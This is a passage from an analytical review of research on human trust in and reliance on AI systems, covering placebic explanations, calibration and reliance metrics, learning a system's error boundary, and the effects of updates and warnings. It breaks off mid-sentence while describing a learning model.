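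Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, examined the same belief in medicine, in five experiments with 2,699 people and a sixth study using online advertisements. They first showed that people overrate their understanding of doctors more than their understanding of algorithms. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a doctor or an algorithm checks skin scans for cancer. They then tried to explain the steps, which exposed gaps in their knowledge, and rated themselves again. In the researchers' early results, the average rating fell from 5.08 to 4.52 for the doctor and from 3.99 to 3.83 for the algorithm.

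In two later experiments, some participants saw a short illustrated explanation of how the doctor or the algorithm works. One explanation showed the algorithm comparing a photograph of a mole with a library of moles known to be harmless or cancerous. Willingness to use the algorithm averaged 5.31 with the explanation and 4.61 without it in the first experiment, and 5.49 and 4.66 in the second. This closed the gap with the doctor in the first experiment and roughly halved it in the second. The explanations did not make people less willing to see a doctor.

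In the sixth study, the researchers ran two versions of a Google advertisement for a skin-cancer app. One stated that the algorithm checks whether moles are cancerous, and the other that it checks how similar moles are to cancerous ones in shape, size and colour. Across 14,013 showings in total, people clicked on the first version 3.29 per cent of the time and the second 6.36 per cent of the time.

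This is some of the best evidence that an explanation makes people more willing to use a system, because it comes from real behaviour and the effect is large. But the explanation was only a few words long, and nobody could use it to predict which moles the app would misjudge, so it can hardly have given people much understanding. The second advertisement was also more specific, which might attract clicks for other reasons. And clicking on an advertisement commits a person to very little, whereas relying on the app would mean not seeing a doctor because it reported a low risk.

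### Explanations with nothing in them

If the feeling of understanding is enough, an explanation without content might work as well as a real one. This idea comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which researchers asked 120 people at a library copier to let them go first. When the request was for only five copies, 60 per cent agreed if they heard no reason, 94 per cent if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93 per cent if the researcher gave the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

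Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same thing with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, and ten saw real ones, which described what the algorithm calculated and how certain it was. The other ten saw "placebic" explanations, which sound like explanations but convey no information. One stated that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm.

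| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the algorithm and its recommendations (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Feeling of having understood the processing (median, 1 to 5) | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

People given empty explanations felt they understood the system as well as people given real ones did, and relied on it as much. But the sample was very small. If empty explanations made no difference, the four salads among the twenty people in the first two groups would all fall in one group about 9 per cent of the time. Eiband and colleagues therefore reported their results descriptively and called for larger studies.

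Some of the effect may also come from a plain claim about performance in the sentences participants read. One group read that they would reach the best result with the recommendation "since it was calculated by the algorithm", which gives an empty reason but still promises a better result. All four people who chose the salad in this group said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, and three others had noticed the promise but put her tastes first. The four who chose the salad in the real-explanation group gave the system's high certainty as their reason, which also concerns how well the system would do and not how it works.

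Other experiments show that a poor explanation can reduce reliance. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) had people use an image classifier that explained its answers. When the explanations made little sense to humans, participants significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, whatever accuracy they had observed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Some received "bogus" explanations, which sound plausible but do not reflect how the AI reached its answer. They were less likely to follow the AI than people who received no explanation, and participants tended towards their own intuitive choices.

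This may be partly because the diet planners could not estimate the app's effect on the mother's weight, so they had little reason to dispute it. But anyone can have an opinion about a pop song, and a stated reason gives them something to disagree with. Similarly, *People trust human nurses more than AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports that participants found nurses more credible than AI as sources of health advice, but that the intuitiveness of the advice often mattered more than who gave it. As the account of intrinsic trust would predict, people seem to look for agreement with what they already believe, which they can do without learning anything about the system.

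Newer work has extended the question to explanations written by language models. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turn the technical output behind forecasts of a household's electricity use into readable prose. Readers then judged the forecasts and rated their own confidence. The prose raised confidence, but a control with placebo text indicated that this was due to the presence of text rather than its content.

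However, the readers in this experiment were the same two language models, standing in for people, so their confidence ratings are at best weak evidence about human trust. The effect was also not uniform. In the first of the five experiments, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.33 with only the basic data to 3.81 with the technical figures added. Adding the prose raised it to 3.92, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

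Lukassen and colleagues cite two 2025 studies by Shymanski and colleagues in which human users found empty ("placebic") explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on. They also cite 2026 work by Spillner and colleagues in which people's reported trust did not match how much they relied on the system. Satisfaction with an empty explanation may therefore not lead people to rely on the system, and the salad experiment is too small to show that it does.

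### Knowing more and relying less

People who know more about AI are sometimes less willing to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) found that people with lower AI literacy, meaning less knowledge of what AI is and how it works, tended to be more receptive to it. Drawing on earlier research, Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026) report in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* that literacy tends to reduce trust when the system is a black box, but that people rely more on AI when they see more practical value in it. Literacy also affects how much value people see, so it could either increase or decrease reliance.

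The argument for shared understanding could still hold if people with more AI literacy were found to be less receptive to AI. Knowing about AI in general differs from knowing how one system works, and even under this argument, understanding a system could make a person more cautious if it revealed weaknesses. That finding would count against the assumption that systems usually turn out better than people had feared, though, because those who know least may start with hopes that are too high. A survey alone couldn't show whether AI literacy makes people less receptive, because people with more of it probably also differ from others in age, education and work. Researchers would have to teach some people about AI and see whether they then used it less.

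Expertise in the task has a similar effect. Logg and colleagues found that national-security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made the professionals less accurate. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, by Zewe, describes research in which non-experts tended to defer to a language model's diagnostic advice even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its mistakes. In both cases the people with less knowledge relied more on the system, but the lay people benefited in the first case and the clinicians in the second.

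These comparisons mix understanding with self-confidence. A layperson who ignores the diagnostic advice can only guess, so she loses more by ignoring it than a clinician does. She might rely on it more even if both understood the model in the same way. Knowledge of numbers also seems to work differently from expertise. In the weight-guessing experiment, participants who were more comfortable with numbers gave slightly *more* weight to the algorithm's advice (a correlation of 0.21), but not to advice from people.

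Trust may also affect how much a person tries to understand. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people used an AI system to check facts and could consult both its explanations and the underlying evidence. Participants who trusted the system more followed its recommendations more often, used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and used the evidence less (−0.29). Both correlations are small, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation in what people used.

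The first correlation does not prove that explanations build trust, because how much people trust a system can also affect whether they check its evidence. One participant explained using the evidence by writing, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". If that is common, the people who know most about whether an answer is right will often be those who were least willing to accept it, and a simple comparison will make understanding look like a cause of distrust.

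### A little control instead

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey also reported in a 2018 paper that people were much more likely to use an imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the permitted change made relatively little difference, so people apparently wanted some control over the result but did not need much.

None of this requires understanding. Suppose the grower's controller lets her move its closing time by up to ten minutes. She learns nothing about how it forecasts frost, and ten minutes will rarely save seedlings that would otherwise have died, so her estimate of its chance of success should barely change. If being able to adjust the time still makes her willing to go to bed, the four premises about prediction cannot explain why.

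One possible explanation is that people are more lenient about errors in a forecast they have adjusted, because it is partly their own. In the 2015 experiments, people tolerated their own mistakes more than the algorithm's. Another possible explanation is that control limits the worst outcomes, but this fits poorly with the finding that very small adjustments work almost as well as larger ones.

Control and understanding can be hard to separate. Haritz and colleagues propose teaching machine learning by having students use a finished model, then change its settings, and then build their own. A student who changes a setting and sees the answers change controls the system and also learns what produces its behaviour. If she trusts the model more afterwards, either the control or the understanding could be the reason. An experiment could separate the two by letting some students change the settings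 without seeing the effects, while others watch the effects of changes that someone else makes.

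## How can one tell whether trust in a system is well placed?

Most of the experiments on explanation and control recorded whether people became more willing to rely on a system. To find out whether they were right to rely on it, researchers have to compare people's trust or behaviour with how good the system is. They can do this in several ways, and the same behaviour can look sensible by one measure and careless by another.

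### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a system's capability. Suppose a journalist's program for transcribing interviews gets 84 words in 100 right overall. Her trust is well calibrated if she expects about that many. If she expects 95, she overtrusts the program and may print a misquotation. If she expects 60, she distrusts it and will retype interviews that needed only light correction.

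Resolution is how much her trust changes when the program's capability changes. Half of her interviews take place in a quiet office, where the program gets 98 words in 100 right, and half in cafés, where it gets 70. If she expects 86 in the office and 82 in a café, her average expectation is exactly right, but her trust has poor resolution because her expectations differ by only 4 words in 100 when the program's results differ by 28.

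Trust can be specific to a function or to a period of time. Suppose a journalist uses a program that transcribes speech well but labels the speakers badly. With high *functional* specificity, she trusts the words and checks the labels, whereas with low functional specificity she has one opinion of the whole program. With high *temporal* specificity, she trusts the transcript less for the minute when a lorry was passing and then returns to her usual level of trust. According to Lee and See, several studies found that some people's trust changed substantially as the automation got better or worse, while other people's hardly changed.

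### Following a system the right number of times

A person can follow a system about as often as it is right and still misplace their trust in it. For example, a museum's program assigns 100 old photographs to decades and gets 80 right. Two volunteers, Ruth and Omar, each accept its suggestion for 80 photographs. Each dates the other 20 unaided and gets half of them right.

| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
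| Right suggestions accepted | 64 | 76 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 16 | 4 |
| Right answers among the 20 dated unaided | 10 | 10 |
| Total right out of 100 | 74 | 86 |

The program is right 80 per cent of the time, and Ruth and Omar each accept 80 per cent of its suggestions. Ruth accepts them indiscriminately, so 80 per cent of those she accepts are right. Omar has noticed that theatrical costumes mislead the program, and he rejects most of its mistakes. Compared with using the program alone, Ruth makes the results worse and Omar makes them better.

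These totals assume that rejecting a suggestion means dating the photograph unaided. If the only question were whether a photograph was taken before 1914, rejecting the program's answer would mean giving the opposite one. Ruth would then score 68 and Omar 92.

Ruth would do best to accept everything. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make the general point that people who cannot detect a system's errors should always follow it if it is better than they are on average, and never if it is worse. Following it 80 per cent of the time makes sense only for someone who can tell which 80 per cent of its advice to follow.

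Accuracy alone can also mislead. If someone persuaded Ruth to accept every suggestion, her score would rise from 74 to 80 without her judgement improving. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) complain in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that research on AI-assisted decisions often conflates how people rely on a system with how good their decisions are.

### Counting what people do

The simplest behavioural measures ignore whether the advice was right. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines two such measures. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that match the system's, and the *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer. The agreement fraction is more ambiguous, because someone who never looked at the advice would still agree with it whenever they and the system happened to reach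 the same answer.

The over-reliance rate usually measures how often people end up with the system's wrong answers, and the under-reliance rate how often they fail to adopt its right ones. But if Ruth already thinks a photograph is from the 1920s and the program wrongly suggests the same, her answer counts as over-reliance even though she would have made the same mistake alone. The soldier-spotting experiments had the same problem.

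Schemmer and colleagues therefore ask people to answer before they see the advice, and count only the cases in which one side was right and the other wrong. They calculate two rates:

- Relative AI reliance = times the person switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the system was right
- Relative self-reliance = times the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ times the person was right at first and the system was wrong

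The researchers tested this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw a program's verdict and could then revise their answer. Among those who saw no explanations, relative AI reliance was about 30 per cent and relative self-reliance about 72 per cent. The researchers took the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but someone who switched at random in 30 per cent of disagreements would score 30 and 70. The two rates must add up to clearly more than 100 to be evidence that people can tell good advice from bad, and here they add up to about 101.5.

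The choice of cases also affects whether trust appears well placed. The program was 86 per cent accurate in general, but the researchers selected reviews so that it was right on only half of those that participants saw. They described the low rate of switching to right answers as severe under-reliance. Yet participants were right slightly more often than the program on these reviews, so a general reluctance to follow it did not reduce their overall accuracy.

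Scoring people's responses to right and wrong advice separately can show differences that a single score would miss. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but did not lead people to override wrong advice more often.

Asking people for their own answer first may change the behaviour under study. For example, few drivers write down their own route before they consult a route planner, and those who did might be less willing to accept its suggestion.

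### The wrong amount, or the wrong cases

Ruth's score may be low because she follows the program too often or too seldom, or because she follows it on the wrong photographs. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a way to separate these two causes. Its "reliance level" is the share of disagreements in which a person goes with the system, so it differs from Ruth's 80 acceptances.

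Suppose a third volunteer, Piotr, sorts 100 photographs into those taken before 1914 and those taken later, first alone and then with the program's answer in view. Alone, he is right on 60, and the program is right on 80. They agree on 60 and are right about 50 of these. They differ on the other 40, where the program is right 30 times and Piotr 10 times. But ten of those 40 show soldiers, and Piotr knows uniforms, so he is right on eight of the ten. He is right on only two of the remaining 30.

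His best policy is to keep his own answer for the soldiers and take the program's for everything else, which scores 50 + 8 + 28 = 86. Guo and colleagues call this the rational benchmark. The baseline is the better score of the two working alone, here 80. The difference of 6 is the most that combining the two can add, and it serves as the unit for measuring losses:

Reliance loss = (benchmark − best score possible at the person's actual reliance level) ÷ 6

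Discrimination loss = (best score possible at that level − actual score) ÷ 6

| What Piotr does in the 40 disagreements | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the program except on soldiers (30 times) | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| Follows it 30 times, at random | 75 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Follows it every time | 80 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Follows it 20 times, at random | 70 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

If Piotr follows the program at the right rate but chooses at random which photographs to follow it on, he does worse than if he follows it every time. A course that warned him against relying on it too much could therefore lower his score unless it also taught him where the program fails.

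The framework also resolves an apparent contradiction in the older way of counting. When a person and a system together do worse than the system alone, the person seems to rely on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the mistakes come from accepting wrong advice, which looks like relying on it too much. Both descriptions fit Ruth, who accepted 16 wrong suggestions and would have scored higher by accepting all 100. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this harmed their performance much less than following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little from adding human judgement, so the design was poorly suited to testing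 whether people could improve on the AI.

The benchmark is the weak point because nobody knows exactly what an ideal person could infer from each case, and when no two cases are alike, there is no way to work it out from the data. For their main analyses, Guo and colleagues used an upper bound that in effect lets the ideal person know the outcome in advance. In Piotr's example, the ideal person would be right in all 40 disagreements and score 90, so Piotr's ordinary mistakes would look like failures of discrimination. The researchers repeated their analysis with a more cautious estimate that groups similar cases together, and they report that their conclusions held.

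### No common yardstick

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers use these measures. It covers 22 experiments, selected from 729 search results, that objectively measured whether people's reliance was appropriate. Ten used the traditional counts of over-reliance and under-reliance, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two measured how much the technology dominated people's decisions, for better or worse. The most common measure was plain accuracy, used in 16 of the 22 experiments.

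Even measures with the same name can be calculated differently. If Piotr follows the program every time, he gives up a right answer in all ten disagreements where he was right. His over-reliance is 100 per cent if the researcher divides by those ten, but 25 per cent under the formula that Raees and Papangelis list, which divides by all 40 disagreements. A reader who compares two experiments without checking the denominators could see a large difference in behaviour where there is none.

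The review also gives reasons for caution in applying its results to working life. Twenty of the experiments used lay people or paid online participants, and seven used a simulated AI. Most tasks had a fixed right answer that people could accept or reject, which is seldom true of text that a language model writes. Raees and Papangelis left out studies that measured only trust or simple agreement, so the counts do not show how common these measures are in trust research generally.

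### Why questionnaires and behaviour diverge

Raees and Papangelis argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. In the hotel-review experiment, explanations raised relative AI reliance from about 30 to 39 per cent, while average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which seems to describe the same fact-checking experiment as *Show me the evidence*, reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's ratings of their reliance on the AI and how often they followed its advice, so the ratings account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

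Some of this gap follows from the definitions, since reliance depends on effort, workload and self-confidence as well as trust. People also usually give one overall rating on a questionnaire, but decide case by case whether to rely on a system. Omar might rate the program highly and still reject its suggestion for a photograph full of theatrical costumes.

Questions about trust may also concern something other than the system's ability. Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether they trusted the AI to keep their best interests in mind, which has little to do with whether it can identify fake hotel reviews. General attitudes to automation predict even less about how people use it. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored *high* on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant,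 while the others caught 19 per cent. Lee and See suggest this may be because trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do.

Behaviour isn't a pure measure of trust either, especially when little is at stake. Since trust requires some risk, Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking a person whether she trusts a system measures neither her trust nor the system's trustworthiness if she already knows the answer or a mistake would do no harm. They sorted seven collections of language tasks by how much reading each task takes and whether a wrong answer could do harm, and found only two or three suitable for studying trust. In one of these, the task is to determine whether a medical trial found that a treatment worked. Their cut-offs were rough judgements, but their argument doesn't depend on them.

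The hotel-review participants received 5.83 euros plus 12 cents for each right answer, so getting all 16 wrong would have cost them only 1.92 euros. A participant who accepted the program's verdicts just to finish sooner would have counted as relying on it, whether or not she trusted it. Such an experiment can still show how people use advice when little depends on it, but it is weaker evidence of how a doctor who might miss a tumour would use it.

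### Changing the system to see whether trust follows

A high rating and a high rate of following can both come from an attractive screen. A well-funded developer may produce both a good interface and a good model, so the two often occur together, but if a user's trust comes from the interface, making the model worse would not reduce it. Such trust is unwarranted even when the system happens to deserve it. Jacovi and colleagues propose a test in three steps:

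1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy it really is, by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with one that is always right.
3. Measure their trust again.

A researcher can test whether trust in a system is warranted by changing the system's accuracy without changing its appearance. The amount by which trust then changes indicates how much of it was warranted. At the museum, for example, a researcher could replace the dating program with one that looks the same but is right half the time. If Ruth's trust does not change, something other than the program's accuracy was causing it.

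In practice, people need a way to notice the change. A volunteer who checks her answers against dated negatives could expect about five of the next ten suggestions to be right, instead of eight, and might notice the difference within an afternoon. Without such checks, she would have no way to tell. The test can also miss trust that has a good basis but adjusts slowly. If Omar trusts the program because the museum tests it every January, its accuracy does cause his trust, through the museum's testing, but a change made in March would not affect his trust until the following January.

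Passing the test doesn't guarantee good calibration. If the program's accuracy falls from 80 to 50 per cent and Ruth's expectation falls from 95 to 90, her trust has responded, but it is still far too high. Someone can also be well calibrated without passing the test, if they judge the program by its interface and arrive at 80 per cent by luck. The test therefore works best alongside a comparison of trust with actual accuracy.

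### Is trust the right thing to measure?

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have applied this approach too broadly. They imagine a hiker at a fork in thick fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. A decision tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. This would count as appropriate reliance under the usual measures, because the advice was correct and she followed it.

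Their explanation draws on a distinction from decision theory. In a "small-world" problem, a person can list the possibilities and their consequences, even if she doesn't know the probabilities. In a "large-world" problem, some of the possibilities or consequences are unknown and she can't find them out. Benk and Sokol think calibrating trust works for small worlds. In large ones, there may be no right answer to compare the advice with, and the system may change what the person wants and therefore the standard for judging it. Trust is also only one way of handling uncertainty. The hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or asked someone more experienced.

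They argue that a better formal treatment of trust, such as the one by Guo and colleagues, would not be enough, because that framework assumes a problem whose possible outcomes and values are already settled. This seems correct, since Piotr's benchmark could not exist without a true date for every photograph.

A better reply is that existing concepts can describe the hiker's mistake. In the terms of Jacovi and colleagues, the tool kept the "contract" of finding the shorter path. If the hiker relied on it to find the safer one, her trust lacked functional specificity. A researcher could show this by comparing the tool's recommendations with records of accidents in bad weather. The case shows that researchers can measure the wrong contract, but it gives no reason to stop measuring trust. Trust is also no less important when other strategies exist, because the hiker needs some idea of how good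 the tool is to choose between following it and waiting for the fog to lift.

The reply does not cover every decision. Suppose someone uses an AI system to think through whether to emigrate, and her idea of a good life changes during the conversation. She can check what the system tells her about visas and rents, and her trust in those answers can be well or badly calibrated. But no later fact will establish that "go" was the right advice, so nobody can calculate a rate of over-reliance for the decision itself. Benk and Sokol would judge such a decision by whether the person's understanding of it reflected her goals and whether she chose a suitable way of making it, but they do not propose a way to score either. They object to researchers applying the idea of trust without checking that its assumptions hold, but they don't claim that trust is irrelevant.

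## Does knowing when a system fails improve reliance on it?

When questions have right answers, relying on a system well means knowing which of its answers to reject. Omar dated more of the museum's photographs correctly than Ruth because he had noticed that the program misdates photographs showing theatrical costumes.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) call the line between a system's right and wrong answers its *error boundary*. They write it as a function f, which takes an input x and the system's answer h(x) and returns "true" if the answer is correct. A user's mental model of the boundary is another function, m, which returns "true" for the cases where she trusts the system. If m matches f, she relies on the system exactly when it is correct.

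A user's idea of when a system fails may never completely match when it actually fails, because she can use only what she can see. A doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets, which the hospital's records leave out, while the system may have test results that she has not read. Suppose a museum's program goes wrong on every photograph from one old scanner. Those errors would look random to volunteers who see only the pictures, although they follow a simple rule.

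### Learning where Marvin fails

Bansal and colleagues used a computer game set on an assembly line to study how people learn an AI's error boundary. Objects of different shapes, sizes and colours came past, and an AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each as defective. The player could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button to get the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned more on average than computing only when Marvin's chance of being right was above 80 per cent.

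The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not learn to spot defects themselves and could earn money only by learning where Marvin failed. In the simplest version, Marvin was wrong about every object that fitted a description such as "small circle" and right about all the others.

On average, players came closer to the best possible earnings as the game went on. One player lost money on a small red circle and began to override Marvin on those, but she kept accepting its answers for small blue circles and lost money again. She learned to override the blue ones too, then made a mistake on a red one. She took about 45 rounds to settle on the real rule, that small circles cause errors whatever their colour. Until then her mental model was too narrow. A player who decided that Marvin fails on *all* small objects would have too broad a model, but she would lose less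 per mistake, because overriding a right answer loses 4 cents and accepting a wrong one loses 16.

Players earned more when one description covered all of Marvin's failures ("red and square") than when it took two ("red and square, or small and circle"). When there was one description, though, earnings rose as it gained conditions, because the failures became more specific. Earnings generally fell as the objects gained visible features, which give a player many more rules to consider. If each feature has two possible values, three features allow 12 descriptions with two conditions, and six allow 60.

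The researchers also made Marvin's errors partly random. The payoffs imply how much a player who knew the description perfectly would gain or lose, on average, by accepting:

| Marvin's error rate on objects that fit the description | Marvin's error rate on other objects | Accepting when the object fits | Accepting when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | −16 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 0% | −13 cents | +4 cents |
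| 70% | 0% | −10 cents | +4 cents |
| 85% | 15% | −13 cents | +1 cent |

When Marvin erred only on objects that fitted the description, the share of players making the best choice grew over the rounds, although randomness slowed their improvement. When it could err on any object, that share hardly changed from about half. The payoffs may partly explain this, since even perfect knowledge of the description was worth little in that version. Each unexpected loss would also have looked like evidence that the player's rule was wrong.

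Two systems with the same accuracy can therefore produce different results when people use them. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a developer should sometimes choose a slightly less accurate system if its failures are easier to learn. But their experiments probably make failures look easier to learn than they are. They hired 25 people for each version and dropped the worst-performing quarter to exclude those who weren't trying, which may also have removed some who tried and failed. Participants could also press a button to get the right answer for free, which few users can do in practice.

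### Why easy errors do the most damage

In two experiments where people searched for targets with an automated aid, trust fell more when the aid failed at something people could easily do themselves. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones, and those errors were either misses or false alarms.

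This may be partly because people can see such errors. Ruth will notice at once if the museum's program dates a photograph of a jet airliner to the 1890s, but she probably won't notice if it dates a studio portrait ten years too early.

Ruth may also conclude that a program that can't date an airliner can't date a portrait, because people who fail at an easy task usually fail at harder ones of the same kind. But the program may have learned from thousands of dated portraits and very few aircraft, which would make portraits easy for it even though they are hard for people. In that case, her mental model of where the program fails is too broad, and she rejects good suggestions on the photographs where she most needs help.

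### When an update moves the boundary

A person learns the error boundary of one particular version of a system. Suppose the museum updates its program, and the new version gets 88 photographs in 100 right instead of 80. It now dates theatrical costumes correctly, but it makes 12 new mistakes, all on seaside scenes that the old version got right. Omar does not know this, so he still accepts 80 suggestions, of which 68 are now right, and dates the other 20 photographs himself, getting ten right as before. His total falls from 86 to 78, although the program gets eight more photographs right.

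In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) introduced a measure of an update's *compatibility* with users' earlier experience, defined as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In Omar's example, the new version keeps 68 of the old version's 80 right answers, so compatibility is 85 per cent. The researchers found that an incompatible update can lower a team's performance even when the new version is more accurate. On three high-stakes classification tasks, standard training methods did not produce compatible updates.

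They propose that developers add a penalty for new errors when retraining the system. A heavier penalty protects more of what users have learned but may reduce accuracy, so developers have to balance the two. For the museum, a simpler remedy would be to tell Omar about the seaside.

### Telling people where a system fails

When developers cannot repair a known weakness, they can still tell users about it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) cites interviews in which developers said they had fixed one problem and then seen the model start failing somewhere unrelated. The study tested short notes about how accurate an AI is on particular groups of cases.

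Their 225 participants each labelled 30 hotel reviews, satellite images or photographs of birds. Some worked alone, and some saw an AI's answers and were told that these were 90 per cent accurate. Others saw the same answers, with a note on every item from a group where the AI did badly. The note on a review with more than three exclamation marks, for example, gave the AI's accuracy as 20 per cent. The "AI" was really a set of prepared answers, which were right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items and three of the ten from the weak groups.

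People who judged reviews with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone, by somewhere between 6 and 22 percentage points. For birds the gain was smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). For satellite images there was no significant difference, perhaps because people working alone were already right about 90 per cent of the time. These comparisons don't separate the effect of the notes from the effect of the AI. The group with both and the group with only the AI did not differ significantly in overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

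The notes helped most clearly with woodpeckers. People who had only the AI's answers were worse at telling red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers than people with no AI, but people who also had the notes were not. Participants could already tell the birds apart and only needed a reason to look for themselves.

With hotel reviews, the notes did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they were attached to. This is surprising, because reversing a genuine-or-fake verdict that is right 20 per cent of the time makes it right 80 per cent of the time. The improvement over working alone came from ordinary reviews, where people followed the AI more. Cabrera and colleagues think that warnings about the weak groups made people more willing to rely on the AI elsewhere. That is plausible, but people who had the AI without notes also did significantly better on ordinary reviews than people working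 alone. People rated the AI's helpfulness, their trust in it and their willingness to use it again about the same with and without the notes.

Warnings can also be more general. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, asked 418 people in the UK to rate an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, some saw no examples of its output, and others saw confident assessments, unconfident ones or one of each. A further group also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's assessment.

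This disclosure affected people's ratings of individual cases, but not consistently. Ventura and colleagues compared those ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The group that saw the disclosure and the group without examples differed significantly in how closely their trust matched the AI's performance on three of the six measures, and in how closely their estimates of its accuracy matched on four. The groups also differed on a general trust questionnaire, but not after the researchers accounted for factors such as people's existing tendency to trust AI. People's ratings did not come to match the AI's performance more closely over the 15 cases.

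Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they read beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The sets accounted for about 31 per cent of the variation in how well people calibrated their trust in individual assessments, while the introductions added about 3 per cent. However, the calibration score is the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance, and for most of the six measures this was its performance on the set that person saw. The sets would therefore account for much of the variation in the score even if everyone gave identical ratings. They accounted for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

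Participants had little chance of learning the AI's error boundary from the disclosure. Someone who reads that small distortions can change an assessment still can't tell whether that happened with the photograph in front of her. Participants also did not find out which assessments were correct, so they could not use the 15 cases to learn where the AI went wrong.

Practice with corrections might work better than reading a warning. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested this kind of practice in *To Err Is AI!*, a study of 234 people. Participants judged ten hotel reviews with an AI's help, then eight more, then another ten. For most participants, the middle eight were a "debugging" exercise in which they corrected the words the AI had highlighted as evidence, decided whether its verdict was right and received feedback on how well they had done. The other 57 people judged the same eight reviews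 without feedback.

| Among those who did the exercise | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% |

The researchers suggest that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have discouraged people from relying on it. The AI was right on eight in ten ordinary reviews but only half of those in the exercise. Yet participants' estimates of its accuracy barely changed, staying at about six reviews in ten. Reliance also did not change significantly more in the groups that did the exercise than in the group that skipped it. Tiredness could account for some of the drop in reliance, since the study took 51 minutes on average.

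He et al. chose at random which of the AI's verdicts in the exercise would be wrong, so people could learn that the AI makes mistakes but little about where it makes them. People who learn only that the AI makes mistakes can become more cautious about all of its verdicts, which is the wrong response when the AI performs better than they do.

### Fifty rounds of feedback

People can learn when to doubt a system if its errors follow a simple pattern and they find out straight away whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

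The AI was right half the time in every group, but the link between its stated confidence and whether it was right varied between groups. In the overconfident version, it typically reported about 88 per cent confidence when right and 50 per cent when wrong, so people did best by doubting any answer given with less than about 75 per cent confidence. In the reversed version, low confidence indicated a right answer.

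| Stated confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 rounds | Correct judgements, last 10 of 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Well centred | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a small model. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

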